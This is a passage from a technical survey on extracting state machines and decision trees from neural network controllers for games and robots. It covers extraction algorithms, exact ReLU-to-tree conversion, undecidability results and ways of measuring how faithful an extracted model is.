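| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 1,931 | 6 | 27 |

The Freeway and Bowling machines have a single observation symbol, so they ignore the screen. The Freeway machine always moves up. The Bowling machine plays a fixed opening and then repeats a loop of actions, which is hard to notice by watching the game. The Pong machine's next state depends only on the observation symbol, so it needs no memory, and a decision tree could have replaced it.

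Scores on Breakout and Space Invaders fell substantially. Breakout scored between 25 and 85 right after the autoencoders were inserted, and fine-tuning raised this to around 400. Koul and colleagues trace the remaining loss to rare moments that the autoencoders reproduce badly, such as when play must be restarted after the board is cleared.

### What minimisation hides

Minimisation preserves a machine's actions but not the meaning of its states. Two moments can end up in the same state simply because the same action suits both. Danesh and colleagues, who include two of the three researchers behind the original method, looked at the game frames that lead into a single state of a minimised Pong machine. The frames showed situations that look quite different to a person.

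Danesh and colleagues therefore start from the full machine and simplify only its drawing. They replace a fixed sequence of states with one arrow, unroll loops that the machine always runs through once, and merge parallel arrows between the same two states. This keeps the behaviour the same and leaves the decision points, where the next state depends on the observation. A Bowling machine with 630 states had five decision points.

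A step called functional pruning then tests whether each decision matters. It removes one branch of a decision point, sends the machine down the most frequent branch instead, and measures the score. If the score drops by no more than a set tolerance, the branch stays out.

The full Pong machine had one decision point, which selected one of three loops based on tiny differences in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. Pruning left a single loop, and the machine still scored 21 without using any input from the screen. Pruning also removed every decision point from the machines for the other six Atari games in the study without lowering their scores.

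This reading is compatible with the earlier one of Pong, in which the action depended on the screen and not on memory, even though the two seem to conflict. Both fit because the games were deterministic. The same frames arrive in the same order every time, so either the current frame or the number of steps so far is enough to determine the action. The minimised machine shows only one of these explanations.

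Results varied across three control tasks with random starting positions. A cart-pole machine pruned to four states kept its full score, and its two remaining decisions made sense, with one depending on the pole's velocity and the other on its velocity and angle. A Lunar Lander machine with 1,389 states still had 230 decision points after pruning. Minimising it to 19 states cut its score from 204.9 to 147. Minimisation preserves behaviour only on the recorded transitions, and random starts probably led the small machine into situations outside the recordings.

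When Danesh and colleagues added randomness to the Atari games, the machines became hard to analyse because different episodes mostly used different states. They suggest that the rounding may be inadequate, or that the network may store many fixed action patterns and pick the nearest one. This matters for robots because noisy sensors rarely produce exactly the same readings twice.

### Machines from robot controllers

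Some robot controllers, such as Boolean networks, have a finite memory from the start and need no rounding. A Boolean network is a set of on/off variables, each updated at every step by a small truth table. Some variables receive sensor signals and others drive the motors. An automatic search designs the network by flipping entries in the truth tables and keeping changes that improve the robot's performance.

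A Boolean network with N variables has 2ᴺ possible states, but a trained one stays within a small part of them. Garattoni, Roli and colleagues (2013), in *Boolean Network Robotics as an Intermediate Step*, recorded the states these networks visited and graphed the transitions. They then mapped clusters of states around a few central ones to the states of a small state machine. They did this for a robot that had to drive along a corridor, which needs no memory, and for one that had to recognise a sequence, which does.

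In *Extracting FSA Descriptions of Robot Behaviours*, Matteini automated this step with a program that applies a series of filters to the graph of recorded states. One filter removes steps during which neither the inputs nor the outputs change, and another removes the start-up phase. Others compress a repeating cycle of states into one state or merge a chain of states with the same output.

For the corridor robot, this reduced 38 states to five plus a start state. The robot drives straight until it detects a wall on one side, turns away from it, and goes straight again once the wall is out of range. The basic turn was so sharp that the robot would have bounced from wall to wall, so the network had learned to alternate turning with driving straight. The extracted machine represents this alternation as one state with a percentage for each action.

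The percentages leave out the order of the actions. According to Matteini, this order rarely affects the result because these robots constantly correct themselves. The filters also discard waiting times. Unlike minimisation, they are not meant to reproduce the network's actions step by step, so the machine describes the robot's behaviour more loosely than a table of every transition would.

Lu and Liu (2019), in *A²*, studied a harder case, a simulated underwater platform that must hold its position against disturbances peaking at 2.6 to 3 newtons with thrust limited to 2 newtons in each direction. Because the platform cannot simply cancel the force, its recurrent controller has to infer the rhythm of the disturbance from past readings.

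Thrust is continuous, so Lu and Liu added a third autoencoder for the actions. Its four three-valued units can represent 81 thrusts, and the controller used 80 of them. Rounding the observations and actions made performance 31 percent worse. Further reinforcement learning reduced the drop to about 10 percent, and rounding the hidden state as well raised it to about 12 percent.

They also changed how they train the hidden-state autoencoder. The hidden state passes through it at every step, so a small error can grow over time. Their training formula penalises the error after one pass and gives ten times as much weight to the error after two passes in a row. They report that this made the controller more stable than the original formula did.

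In 400 simulated runs the controller visited 16,931 different state codes. Minimisation reduced them to 114, still too many to understand, partly because each run had its own disturbance and used its own part of the machine. Lu and Liu then kept only the states that appeared in at least 17 of 20 runs, which left six. One was the starting state, with almost no thrust, and the other five pushed at full power in every direction.

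In 14 of the 20 runs, the platform settled into a repeating cycle among these states, in step with the disturbance. Engineers already design controllers that switch between full-power settings for systems that often reach their limits, so the network learned a known strategy. The six-state version cannot run the platform. It leaves out all the states in between, so it explains only part of what the controller does.

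### Training a network whose memory is easy to read

Researchers can also choose a network type that makes extraction simple. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small controllers that move over a grid of symbols, reading and writing one cell at a time, to add, multiply and simulate simple computers called Turing machines. The work did not involve robots, but the controllers learned as a robot might, from recordings of an expert's observations and actions, without access to the expert's memory.

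Each controller updates its hidden state by multiplying it by a matrix that depends on the symbol it has just read. Papazov and colleagues extract a state machine from it in one of two ways. Their clustering method, metric extraction, runs the controller on random inputs and links any two hidden states closer together than a distance ε. Each linked group becomes a state of the machine. If a state leads to two different next states after the same symbol, the method tries merging those next states. If this creates a contradiction, it halves ε and starts again. In one experiment, the extracted machine stopped changing after 23 recorded runs.

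The other way requires a variant of the controller in which each matrix column gives the probabilities of moving to each next state. Additional training pushes these probabilities toward 0 or 1, and the extracted machine always takes the most likely next state.

Papazov and colleagues give eight proofs that the recovered machines carry out the expert's algorithm exactly on inputs of any length, although the addition controllers had trained on numbers of at most three digits. GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs and the researchers checked them. These proofs are possible because the tasks have a known correct algorithm and a finite list of symbols, unlike tasks that rely on a drone's camera or laser scanner.

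### Learning a machine by asking questions

The remaining methods use only the network's inputs and outputs. The classic one is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. It assigns two histories of observations to the same state if they lead to the same actions under every possible continuation. L* tests this with two kinds of query. In a membership query, it feeds a chosen sequence of observations to the system and records the action. In an equivalence query, it proposes a complete machine and receives either confirmation that the machine is correct or a counterexample, which is a sequence on which the machine and the system differ.

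Suppose a recurrent network controls a robot that stops permanently after its bumper has been hit twice. At each step the network observes either "bump" or "clear". L* first queries the network for its action before any observation, after one "bump" and after one "clear". The action is "drive" in all three cases, so L* proposes a one-state machine that always drives. The equivalence query returns two bumps as a counterexample, because the robot then stops.

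L* now adds "bump" and "bump, bump" to its list of histories. The empty history and "bump" both have the action "drive", but after one more bump, the robot keeps driving in the first case and stops in the second. L* therefore adds "one more bump" as a test and fills in this table.

| History | Action now | Action after one more bump | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | drive | drive | A |
| bump | drive | stop | B |
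| bump, bump | stop | stop | C |
| clear | drive | drive | A |
| bump, clear | drive | stop | B |
| bump, bump, bump | stop | stop | C |
| bump, bump, clear | stop | stop | C |

The top three rows give three states. The other four rows extend those histories by one observation, and each matches one of the three states, so every state now has a next state for both observations. The second equivalence query finds no difference. L* needed the answers to 11 different sequences and did not use the network's hidden state.

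Membership queries are easy to answer for a neural network, because anyone can run it on any sequence. Equivalence queries are harder, because nobody can compare a machine and a network on every possible sequence. In practice, people test many sequences and treat the two as equivalent if they find no difference. L* also needs a short list of possible observations, and it includes queries about sequences that could never occur. If a robot always backs away after a bump, for example, "bump, bump, bump" may be physically impossible, but L* still includes it.

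*Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (Pan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adapted L* to robot arms, using camera images, joint positions and movements recorded from either a trained policy or human demonstrations. A clustering algorithm first assigns each observation one of a finite set of symbols, and a recurrent network condenses each history into a list of numbers.

Pan and colleagues have no system to query, so they use the recordings instead. In place of a membership query, they find every recorded moment whose history resembles a given one and collect the actions and histories that followed. If one of those later histories resembles no known state, it becomes a new state. In place of an equivalence query, they trace test recordings through the machine. If at some step no path matches the symbols and approximately matches the actions, they add the histories up to that step as new states.

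The result is a Mealy machine, in which the action depends on both the state and the current observation. Mealy machines often need fewer states than Moore machines. In the wheeled robot's table, for example, the rows for FORWARD and LEFT are identical, so a Mealy machine can merge them, and its state only has to record whether the last action was a right turn.

On a peg-insertion task, the method succeeded in 85.6 percent of attempts, compared with 86.7 percent for the policy that supplied its image encoder. On a five-stage sequence of household-style tasks, it raised the success rate of a large pretrained policy from 90.6 to 96.8 percent. Each connection in the machine stores only an average movement, and a second neural network corrects it at every step. That network can change any action, so the success rates don't measure how well the machine would do alone.

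The extracted structure is still informative. In a brick-stacking task, the machine had a loop at the alignment stage that nobody had programmed. If the camera image did not match the symbol that should come before insertion, the robot stayed in the loop and tried again.

### Learning a machine from traces

Alergia, an older algorithm, learns from a fixed set of traces (recorded sequences of observations and actions) without querying the controller. It first arranges the traces in a tree, where traces with the same beginning share a branch. It then compares pairs of points in the tree and merges two points into one state if what happened next looks statistically the same at both, and also at all the points that follow them.

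Suppose the robot drove forward 90 times out of 100 at one point in the tree and 88 times out of 100 at another. The difference could easily be due to chance, so the two points can merge. A third point where it drove forward 20 times out of 100 stays separate. Rare situations are the most likely to be merged by mistake, because the test is less reliable with little data. If the counts are 9 out of 10 and 6 out of 10, a standard test at the 5 percent level finds no significant difference, and the points merge even if the network treats them differently.

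In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) applied Alergia to recurrent policies for planning problems in which the controller cannot see the full situation. They recorded over a million steps of each policy. They also developed an alternative, the self-interpretable network, because Alergia struggles with long lists of observations and actions.

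A self-interpretable network is a new recurrent network trained to predict the original network's actions from the same traces. Its memory has a fixed number of possible states, which the user chooses in advance. Bottleneck insertion sets no such limit, and its number of possible codes triples with each added unit. During training, the memory is a soft mixture of states that gradually sharpens toward a single state, so there is no need to treat a rounding step as if it had no effect. After training, the researchers run the network on every combination of state and observation and record the results in a table.

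The table below shows three of their problems. The score is the probability of reaching a target. It comes from simulation for the original networks, and a model checker computed it exactly for the machines. The average number of states is in brackets.

| Problem | Possible observations | Original network | Alergia machine | Self-interpretable network's machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 889 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 (3) |
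| Evade | 158,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 (3) |
| Intercept | 21,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6) | 0.99 (3) |

The machines lose little performance, but they are hard to read even with only three states. They are Mealy machines, so each state has an entry for every observation. The drone machine has 3 × 889 = 2,667 entries, and the Evade machine has up to 474,000. Model checkers can handle tables of this size, but a person would need a further simplification, such as a decision tree for each state.

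Extraction was harder when one controller had to work in many versions of a problem. In one obstacle-avoidance problem with 7,056 versions, the gap between the network and the extracted machine widened as the network improved. Hudák and colleagues then trained the same kind of surrogate without restricting it to discrete memory states, and it matched the original network, so the gap came from the machine's limit of ten states. They also use the verified weaknesses of each machine to choose what the network trains on next.

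### Pairs that no run recorded

An extracted machine that runs on a robot needs a next state for every pair of state and observation it meets. The transition table has a cell for each combination of state and observation, and the recordings usually fill only a tiny part of it. Lu and Liu's 400 runs contained 80,000 steps, while their table had 16,931 × 15,619 cells, or about 264 million. Even if every step had filled a different cell, 99.97 percent of the table would have been blank. Many of the missing pairs may be impossible and others only rare, but the recordings don't show which ones.

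The methods deal with a blank pair in different ways.

| Method | What happens to a pair that was never recorded |
|---|---|
| Bottleneck insertion (Koul and colleagues; Lu and Liu) | The cell is blank, and minimisation may fill it by merging states |
| Unminimised machine (Danesh and colleagues) | The machine has no arrow for it |
| Boolean-network graph (Matteini) | The machine has no arrow for it |
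| Clustering of hidden states (Papazov and colleagues) | The transition stays undefined |
| Most likely next state (Papazov and colleagues) | The trained probabilities supply a next state for every pair |
| L* | No pair is left out, because L* asks about each one |
| L* adapted to recordings (Pan and colleagues) | The machine has no connection for it and no average movement |
| Alergia (Hudák and colleagues) | There are no counts from which to estimate a next state |
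| Self-interpretable network (Hudák and colleagues) | The trained surrogate network supplies a next state for every pair |

Merging memory states fills in missing transitions without anyone noticing. Suppose the wheeled robot's network has two separate memories that both produce a right turn. In one, the robot is turning away from a neighbour, and it next drives forward if the view is clear and the target lies to the left. In the other, it is turning right toward its target, and it would next turn left in the same situation, but no recorded run contains that case. Because the two memories produce the same action and never disagree in the recordings, minimisation can merge them. The merged machine then drives forward in both cases, although the network would turn left in the second.

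In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici had the same difficulty with a network that predicts the next word of a sentence. They call an unrecorded transition "dead" and give every possible next state a probability of zero. Their algorithm starts with a single state, splits states whose output or next state is ambiguous, and merges states that the recorded data don't distinguish.

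A state whose transitions are all dead never contradicts another state with the same output, so it can merge with any of them. Compatibility is also not transitive. State A may be compatible with B, and B with C, while A and C differ, because B has dead transitions where A and C disagree. The algorithm then has to choose which states to merge, because the data don't determine the choice. Jacobsson and colleagues merged all three and acknowledge that this will not always work, though it did in their experiments.

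A method that fills every cell is not necessarily more accurate. The self-interpretable network fills in unrecorded pairs by extrapolating from other pairs. In the controllers that Papazov and colleagues trained, the initial settings make every state lead back to itself, so an entry that training hardly changed may just reflect that default. Of the methods in the table, only L* queries the original network about each pair, and it needs a short list of observations to do so.

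Perfect agreement with the recordings doesn't guarantee that the machine is correct either. Papazov and colleagues built a 14-state machine for binary addition that reproduces every expert recording on numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. The correct machine has 11 states, and more recordings of short numbers would not distinguish the two.

For robot teams, a larger or denser group is the equivalent of longer numbers. If engineers record five drones flying well apart, the table may have no entry for a drone with neighbours on three sides. Engineers can give the machine a default, such as staying in the same state or hovering, but they choose this rule themselves rather than extracting it from the network. With bottleneck insertion, they can instead use the altered network to compute the next state, since it can do this for any observation. The drone would then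 have to carry the network as well as the extracted machine.

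## Can the extracted model behave exactly like the network?

Any memoryless network built from the most common kind of unit can be copied exactly by a decision tree, although the tree may be too large to use. A recurrent network may have no state machine that copies it exactly, and no algorithm can determine in every case whether a proposed state machine is an exact copy.

### Why a ReLU network is also a tree

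A feedforward network passes its inputs through one or more layers of units and has no memory. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The unit is off when it outputs 0 and on when it outputs the sum, which is a linear function of its inputs.

Once we know which units are on, the network is one linear formula, because a weighted sum of linear formulas is linear. Each unit in the first layer switches on or off at a straight boundary, and these boundaries divide the space of readings into regions. Units in later layers divide the regions further. A tree can reproduce the network by testing the units one at a time, layer by layer. Each test checks whether some weighted sum of the readings is above 0, and each leaf holds the formula for its region.

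*Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (Orfanos and Lelis, 2023) proves that a tree built this way gives the same output as the network for every input. The tree needs one level of tests per unit, so its size can double with each added unit. Conversely, *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that M units are enough to represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves, which is about 4.3 billion leaves for 32 units.

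### A conversion by hand

Take a simplified wheeled robot with two readings. The distance to the neighbour ahead is d, in metres, and the speed at which the gap is closing is v, in metres per second. Suppose v never exceeds 1. The network has two hidden units, A and B, and gives each of two actions a score:

- A = max(0, 1 − d)
- B = max(0, v − d)
- score for driving forward = 0.5
- score for turning right = A + B

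The robot takes the action with the higher score and drives forward if the scores tie. Unit A is on when the neighbour is less than 1 m away, and unit B is on when the gap would close within a second.

The tree tests unit A first. If d is 1 or more, A is off. B is also off, because v is at most 1, so v − d cannot be positive. Turning right scores 0, and the robot drives forward. If d is below 1, A is on and the tree must also test B. The table gives the result.

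| Is d < 1? | Is v > d? | Score for turning right | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Never | 0 | Forward |
| Yes | No | 1 − d | Right if d < 0.5, otherwise forward |
| Yes | Yes | 1 + v − 2d | Right if 2d − v < 0.5, otherwise forward |

The tree has four tests and five leaves. At d = 0.6 and v = 0.8, the network computes A = 0.4 and B = 0.2, so turning right has the highest score, 0.6. The tree reaches the last row, where 2d − v is 0.4, and also turns right. At the same distance with v = 0.2, turning right scores only 0.4, and both controllers drive forward.

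This tree is larger than it needs to be. Turning right whenever d < 0.5 or 2d − v < 0.5 gives the same action for every possible reading with only two tests. The conversion follows the network's units, some of whose boundaries don't affect the action. An ordinary tree cannot match the slanted boundary 2d − v = 0.5 exactly.

### Leaving out impossible branches

The conversion above skipped the case in which A is off and B is on, because no reading can produce it. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, do this automatically for controllers that pick the highest-scoring action. At each node, their algorithm applies the following rules:

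1. If some unit could still be either on or off for the readings that reach this node, split on that unit.
2. If every unit is settled but more than one action could still score highest, split on which of two actions scores higher.
3. Otherwise, make the node a leaf with the winning action.

The algorithm finds out what is still possible by solving linear programs, standard calculations that can determine whether any point satisfies a set of linear inequalities. Chang and colleagues prove that the finished tree chooses the same action as the network for every input.

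Their size bound relies on the fact that 32 straight lines, one per unit, can cut a plane into at most 529 pieces. A layer of 32 units has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, on/off patterns, but with two readings as input, at most 529 of them can occur in the first layer. For a fixed number of inputs and layers, the size of the tree grows only polynomially with the width of the layers, but the exponent is the number of inputs times the number of layers. With four inputs, up to 41,449 patterns can occur in the first layer. With 50 inputs, as in the drone team's observations, all 4.3 billion are possible, so the bound doesn't guarantee any saving, though a trained network may still use far fewer patterns.

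Chang and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, using networks with at most 32 units per layer, and converted each network in under a minute. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley. They wanted to prove that the car reaches the hilltop within a set number of steps from every position in a small starting interval. In CartPole, the pole has to be within a set angle of upright at the end.

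They first gave a solver the entire run at once, with one copy of the controller for every time step, but this worked only for short runs. For a MountainCar network with a single hidden unit, the solver exceeded its limit of 60,000 seconds (almost 17 hours) on runs of more than 38 steps. With the equivalent three-leaf tree, it handled runs of up to 64 steps. For CartPole, it failed on runs of more than 10 steps with every controller.

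The researchers then broke the run into short pieces. The solver computes a box that contains every state the system could reach after one or two steps, then starts again from that box. Checking the tree this way was up to 21 times as fast as checking the network for MountainCar over 200 steps, and up to twice as fast for CartPole over 25 steps. The advantage grew with the number of layers in the network. A network adds variables for its hidden units to the solver's problem, while a tree only adds tests on the inputs. However, the boxes also contain states that the system never reaches, so the solver may fail to prove a property that is true.

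In this work, the network still controls the system, and only the solver uses the tree. A large, exact tree works well here because nobody has to read it and the controller does not have to run it.

### What exactness costs

An exact tree is usually hard to read. Orfanos and Lelis trained a pendulum controller with a single hidden unit, so its tree has only one test, whether 7.78 − 15.7x − 21.7y − 8.48ω is at most 0, where x and y are the cosine and sine of the pendulum's angle and ω is its angular velocity. If a controller had 50 sensor values, each test could combine all 50. Penalizing large weights during training can remove some of the terms, but this works best for networks with one hidden layer.

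They also found a mountain-car policy that is easy to explain. Velocity dominates every formula in it, so they could shorten it to a rule that accelerates left if the car is moving left, and accelerates right otherwise. The short rule is an approximation, and the return fell from 92.8 to 92.2. They assumed that their trees were readable and did not test this with people.

Another way to keep the tree small is to train a small network. Orfanos and Lelis trained networks with 32 hidden units on eight control tasks and ran each for 100 episodes. The networks used only about 200 to 5,000 on/off patterns, depending on the task. Removing the unused branches cut the trees from 32 levels to roughly 8 to 12, but a pruned tree may not match the network in situations that did not come up in those episodes.

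In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025), Monke, Fresz and colleagues also build only the branches that the training data reaches. They estimate that converting a network with 10,000 hidden units would take 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory. A pattern missing from the data has no branch, much like a blank cell in an extracted state machine's table, but engineers can add the branch later if they still have the network. The researchers acknowledge that their trees may be too complex to understand, so they use them to calculate how much each input contributes to the output.

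Exactness also depends on the units. Smooth units, such as those that use tanh, have no straight pieces, so a tree can only approximate them with line segments. Even with ReLU units, the tree and the network match only up to rounding errors, so they could produce different actions for a reading that falls almost exactly on a boundary.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent ReLU network that runs for a fixed number of steps can also be converted into a tree. Monke and colleagues treat each time step as another set of layers, so the tree's depth grows in proportion to the number of steps. A network with 32 units that makes 1,000 decisions would need a tree with 32,000 levels of tests.

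A state machine avoids this growth by reusing its states, but it has only finitely many of them, and a network's memory need not be finite. For example, a robot that drives away from its base and must return by the same number of steps can track its distance with one hidden unit that adds 1 for every step out and subtracts 1 for every step back. A state machine needs a separate state for each distance, so a machine with 100 states must use the same state for some different distances beyond 100 steps.

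Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) proved in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* that no algorithm can always decide whether a recurrent network and a finite-state machine are equivalent. Their networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units, weights that are exact fractions, and hidden-state values that can have any number of digits. The networks are language models that assign a weight to every string of symbols, and these string weights need not add up to 1. The machines are probabilistic automata, which also assign a weight to every string.

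The proof builds on an older result that such networks can run any computer program by storing its memory in the digits of their hidden units. For any program, Marzouk and de la Higuera construct a network with one unit that stays at 0 until the program stops. As long as the unit is 0, the network assigns the same weights as a certain one-state machine. The two are therefore equivalent only if the program runs forever, and no algorithm can decide that for every program.

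They also considered easier versions of the question, some of them for networks whose weights form a proper probability distribution.

| Question | Networks covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Are the network and the machine equal on all strings? | One ReLU layer, exact fractions | No algorithm can always decide |
| How far apart are they, by any distance measure? | One ReLU layer, exact fractions | No algorithm can always compute it |
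| Are they equal on all strings up to a given length? | One ReLU layer, exact fractions | EXP-hard, so no algorithm is fast in every case |
| Does any string's probability differ by more than c? | Proper probabilities, any computable unit | An algorithm can always decide |
| Does any string's probability differ by more than c, up to a given length? | Proper probabilities, any computable unit | NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case |

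The fourth question can be answered because probabilities add up to 1. An algorithm can go through the strings one by one until those covered have a total probability of at least 1 − c under both models. Each remaining string then has a probability of at most c under each model, so the two models' probabilities for it can't differ by more than c.

These theorems are about language models, and Marzouk's master's thesis, *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020), leaves for future work networks that turn one sequence into another, as a controller does. However, the argument about programs that never stop also applies to controllers. If the robot drives while the special unit is 0 and halts when it changes, the network matches a one-state "always drive" machine only if the program runs forever.

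These results rule out a general method for proving equivalence, though not a proof for one particular network, so the equivalence queries in L\* have to rely on testing in practice. Comparing two extracted machines is much easier. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) proves that the equivalence of two recurrent networks is undecidable, but notes that the equivalence of two deterministic weighted automata can be checked in time that grows only with the cube of their total number of states.

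Making the network narrow does not help either. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies ReLU networks that are many layers deep but only four units wide, and that take their own output as their next input. With exact fractions and no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can always decide whether some starting point in one region ever leads to another region. With a limit, an algorithm can, but the problem is NP-complete even if its difficulty is measured against the number of steps itself. The result matters for memoryless controllers too, because a controller and its surroundings form a loop of this kind, and the surroundings can act as the memory.

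Real computers store numbers with a fixed number of bits, so in principle an exact finite-state machine exists for a network running on one. That machine can be far too large to write down. A network with 32 hidden units of 32 bits each has 2¹⁰²⁴ (about 10³⁰⁸) possible memory values. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) uses the same limit for a related family of models with memory. If such a model accepts any string, it accepts one below a certain length, because in a longer string the memory must repeat and the part between the repeats can be cut out. By the same reasoning, if a fixed-precision network and a state machine ever disagree, they disagree on some input within a known number of steps. That number may be extremely large, and Marzouk and de la Higuera note that the NP-hard problem in the table stays NP-hard even when each hidden unit has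 only two bits.

### What equality covers

A tree that is equal to a network gives the same action as the network for every list of readings. A team of robots running the tree would therefore behave exactly like a team running the network, however crowded it gets. An approximate tree can't guarantee this, even with a bound on its error, because small differences can add up as the robots react to one another.

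But equality covers only one controller's inputs and outputs. If the network makes the team jam, the tree does too. Equality also doesn't show that the readings are right, and the drones that Choi and colleagues trained get their readings from separate software. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) concludes that correctness depends on how a policy interacts with its surroundings over time, and increasingly on its history and on decisions that several agents make separately.

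A proof about an exact tree therefore still needs a model of the world. Chang and colleagues replaced the cosine in MountainCar's equations with two straight lines, one above it and one below, because their solver could not handle the curve. Their checks cover any motion the equations allow when the cosine is replaced by a value between those lines, but not a real car whose wheels slip or whose motor responds late.

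## How is the faithfulness of an extracted model measured?

Engineers have several ways to measure how much an extracted model differs from its network. A model that looks more faithful than another by one measure may look less faithful by a different one.

*Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues, 2020) starts from definitions that Andrews, Diederich and Tickle gave in 1995 for classification networks. Accuracy is the probability that the extracted rules give the right answer, and fidelity is the probability that they give the network's answer. A robot rarely has a single right answer at each step, so for controllers the return replaces accuracy. The 1995 definitions also cover comprehensibility, measured by the number of rules and conditions, and consistency, meaning whether the extracted rules remain stable when the network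 is retrained.

### Six measures

| Measure | How to compute it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the network's states | Run the network and count how often the surrogate would choose the same action | Situations that only the surrogate gets into |
| Agreement on the surrogate's states | Run the surrogate and count how often the network would choose the same action | Situations that only the network gets into |
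| Cost-weighted difference | Average the reward that the surrogate's choices lose, as estimated for the network | Errors in the estimates |
| Difference in return | Run each controller and compare the average returns | Different behaviour that earns the same reward |
| Distance between value functions | Run each controller from many starting states and compare the returns state by state | Different behaviour that earns the same reward |
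| Worst-case difference | Search all possible states for the largest difference | How rarely the worst state occurs |

The first two rows give fidelity on two different state distributions. For the wheeled robot in the first section, these values were 98 and 50 percent. To measure agreement on the surrogate's states, engineers run the robot under the surrogate's control and compute what the network would have done at each step. A recurrent network has to receive every observation from that run, or its hidden state will reflect a different history. The training loop in *MAVIPER* already collects such records, but a fair test needs new runs because the tree has been fitted to the old ones.

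Agreement should also be compared with a baseline, such as a tree that always picks the most common action. One network that Qian and colleagues trained to play the maze game MsPacman chose a single action in all 173,506 recorded decisions. A tree with one leaf matches it perfectly, so they treat that result as uninformative. Likewise, if a drone hovers in 90 percent of its decisions, a tree that always hovers has 90 percent fidelity.

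If the action is a number, such as a force, the outputs of the two controllers will almost never match exactly. Al-Tamari and Kadour therefore report the mean squared error between the tree's force and the network's, and R², the share of the variation in the network's force that the tree reproduces. They report the success rate and return separately. A tree with a high R² can still produce the chattering described earlier. Suppose again that the network's force is four times the pole's tilt, for tilts from −0.1 to 0.1, and the tree divides that range into 16 equal leaves. If all tilts are equally common, R² is 0.996. At a tilt of 0.001, though, the network pushes with a force of 0.004 and the tree with 0.025, about six times as hard.

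The cost-weighted measure averages the reward that the surrogate loses with each choice, which is the gap V(s) − Q(s, a) from the section on decision trees. *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (Mern, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses this gap to build a different kind of tree, which lists the actions a controller is likely to take next from one starting situation. The method groups situations under one action as long as the total gap stays below a threshold.

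In a small grid world, the return fell by 5.7 percent with a strict threshold of 0.005 but by only 3.1 percent with a loose one of 0.1. This is probably because the looser threshold produced shorter trees, so the original controller took over again sooner. The difference could also be chance, since each figure has a standard error of one percentage point.

### Value functions and worst cases

Dahlin and colleagues compare the value functions of the network and its surrogate, which give each controller's expected return from each starting state. They estimate these functions by running both controllers from a grid of states, then divide the root mean square difference between the two sets of values by the largest absolute value. This is meant to capture what each controller does over a whole run, which comparing single actions cannot do.

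Dahlin and colleagues compared agreement and the distance between value functions on MountainCar, using extracted trees of depth 2 to 9. Agreement, measured on a grid of 10,000 states, rose steadily with depth, and trees of depth 7 or more matched the network's return or slightly beat it. The distance between value functions, measured from 400 starting states, barely changed and grew slightly with depth. They concluded that agreement predicted the return better on this task. One weakness of the distance is that it increases whether a surrogate does better or worse than the network.

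On cart-pole, neither the distance nor the agreement clearly tracked the return of the soft trees, in which each test gives a probability instead of a yes or no. A likely reason is that many states in the test grid hardly ever occur. The grid covers tilts of up to 12 degrees and carts near the end of the track, but every episode starts with the pole almost upright and the cart near the centre, and a good controller keeps them there.

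A worst-case difference covers every state, however rare. For controllers that choose from a short list of actions, measuring how much reward the worst disagreement loses is more useful than checking whether one exists, since almost every approximate surrogate disagrees with the network somewhere. Sampling gives only a lower bound on the largest difference. For small ReLU networks, engineers can instead search each linear region with a solver, as in the exact conversions of the previous section. The drawback of a worst-case measure is that one state can determine the result, even if the robot never reaches it.

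### Equal return, different behaviour

Suppose a wheeled robot meets a stationary neighbour halfway to its target. The network steers it past on the right and the surrogate steers it past on the left, but both reach the target in the same number of steps and earn equal returns. The difference in steering matters when two robots meet head-on, because they miss each other if each moves to its own right but collide if one moves to its left.

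Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, found a similar mismatch in a simulated electricity grid with 14 substations. A neural network controlled the grid by choosing among 219 ways of switching its connections. They extracted a decision tree with 100 leaves and a random forest that combines the outputs of 100 trees.

| Controller | Agreement with the network's most likely action | Average return | Episodes that lasted the full three weeks, out of 100 |
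|---|---|---|---|
| Network | – | 4,529.9 | 37 |
| Decision tree | 78.3% | 5,584.0 | 59 |
| Random forest | 63.3% | 5,580.6 | 59 |

The tree and the forest differ by 15 points in agreement with the network but get almost the same return, and both get a higher return than the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network did worse because it was only partly trained and sometimes picked a poor action at random, whereas the tree and forest always choose the same action for the same input.

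They also scrambled the inputs one group at a time to see which ones each controller relied on. The network relied mainly on how heavily the power lines were loaded, while the tree and forest relied mainly on how the substations were connected. An operator who read the tree to understand the network's decisions would therefore get the wrong reasons. The tree's rules may also fail when the same connections occur under different electrical conditions.

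The return also did not reflect a risky moment in one episode, when the tree kept the grid running to the end but briefly pushed a line above 120 percent of its rated load. Dmitruka and Freivalds do not regard the tree as certified and recommend separate safety filters.

Two controllers can also have equal returns because both are bad. When Mern and colleagues made the agent in their grid world move in a random direction half the time, the original and the surrogate both did very poorly, and the difference between them was not significant.

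### Similar actions, different return

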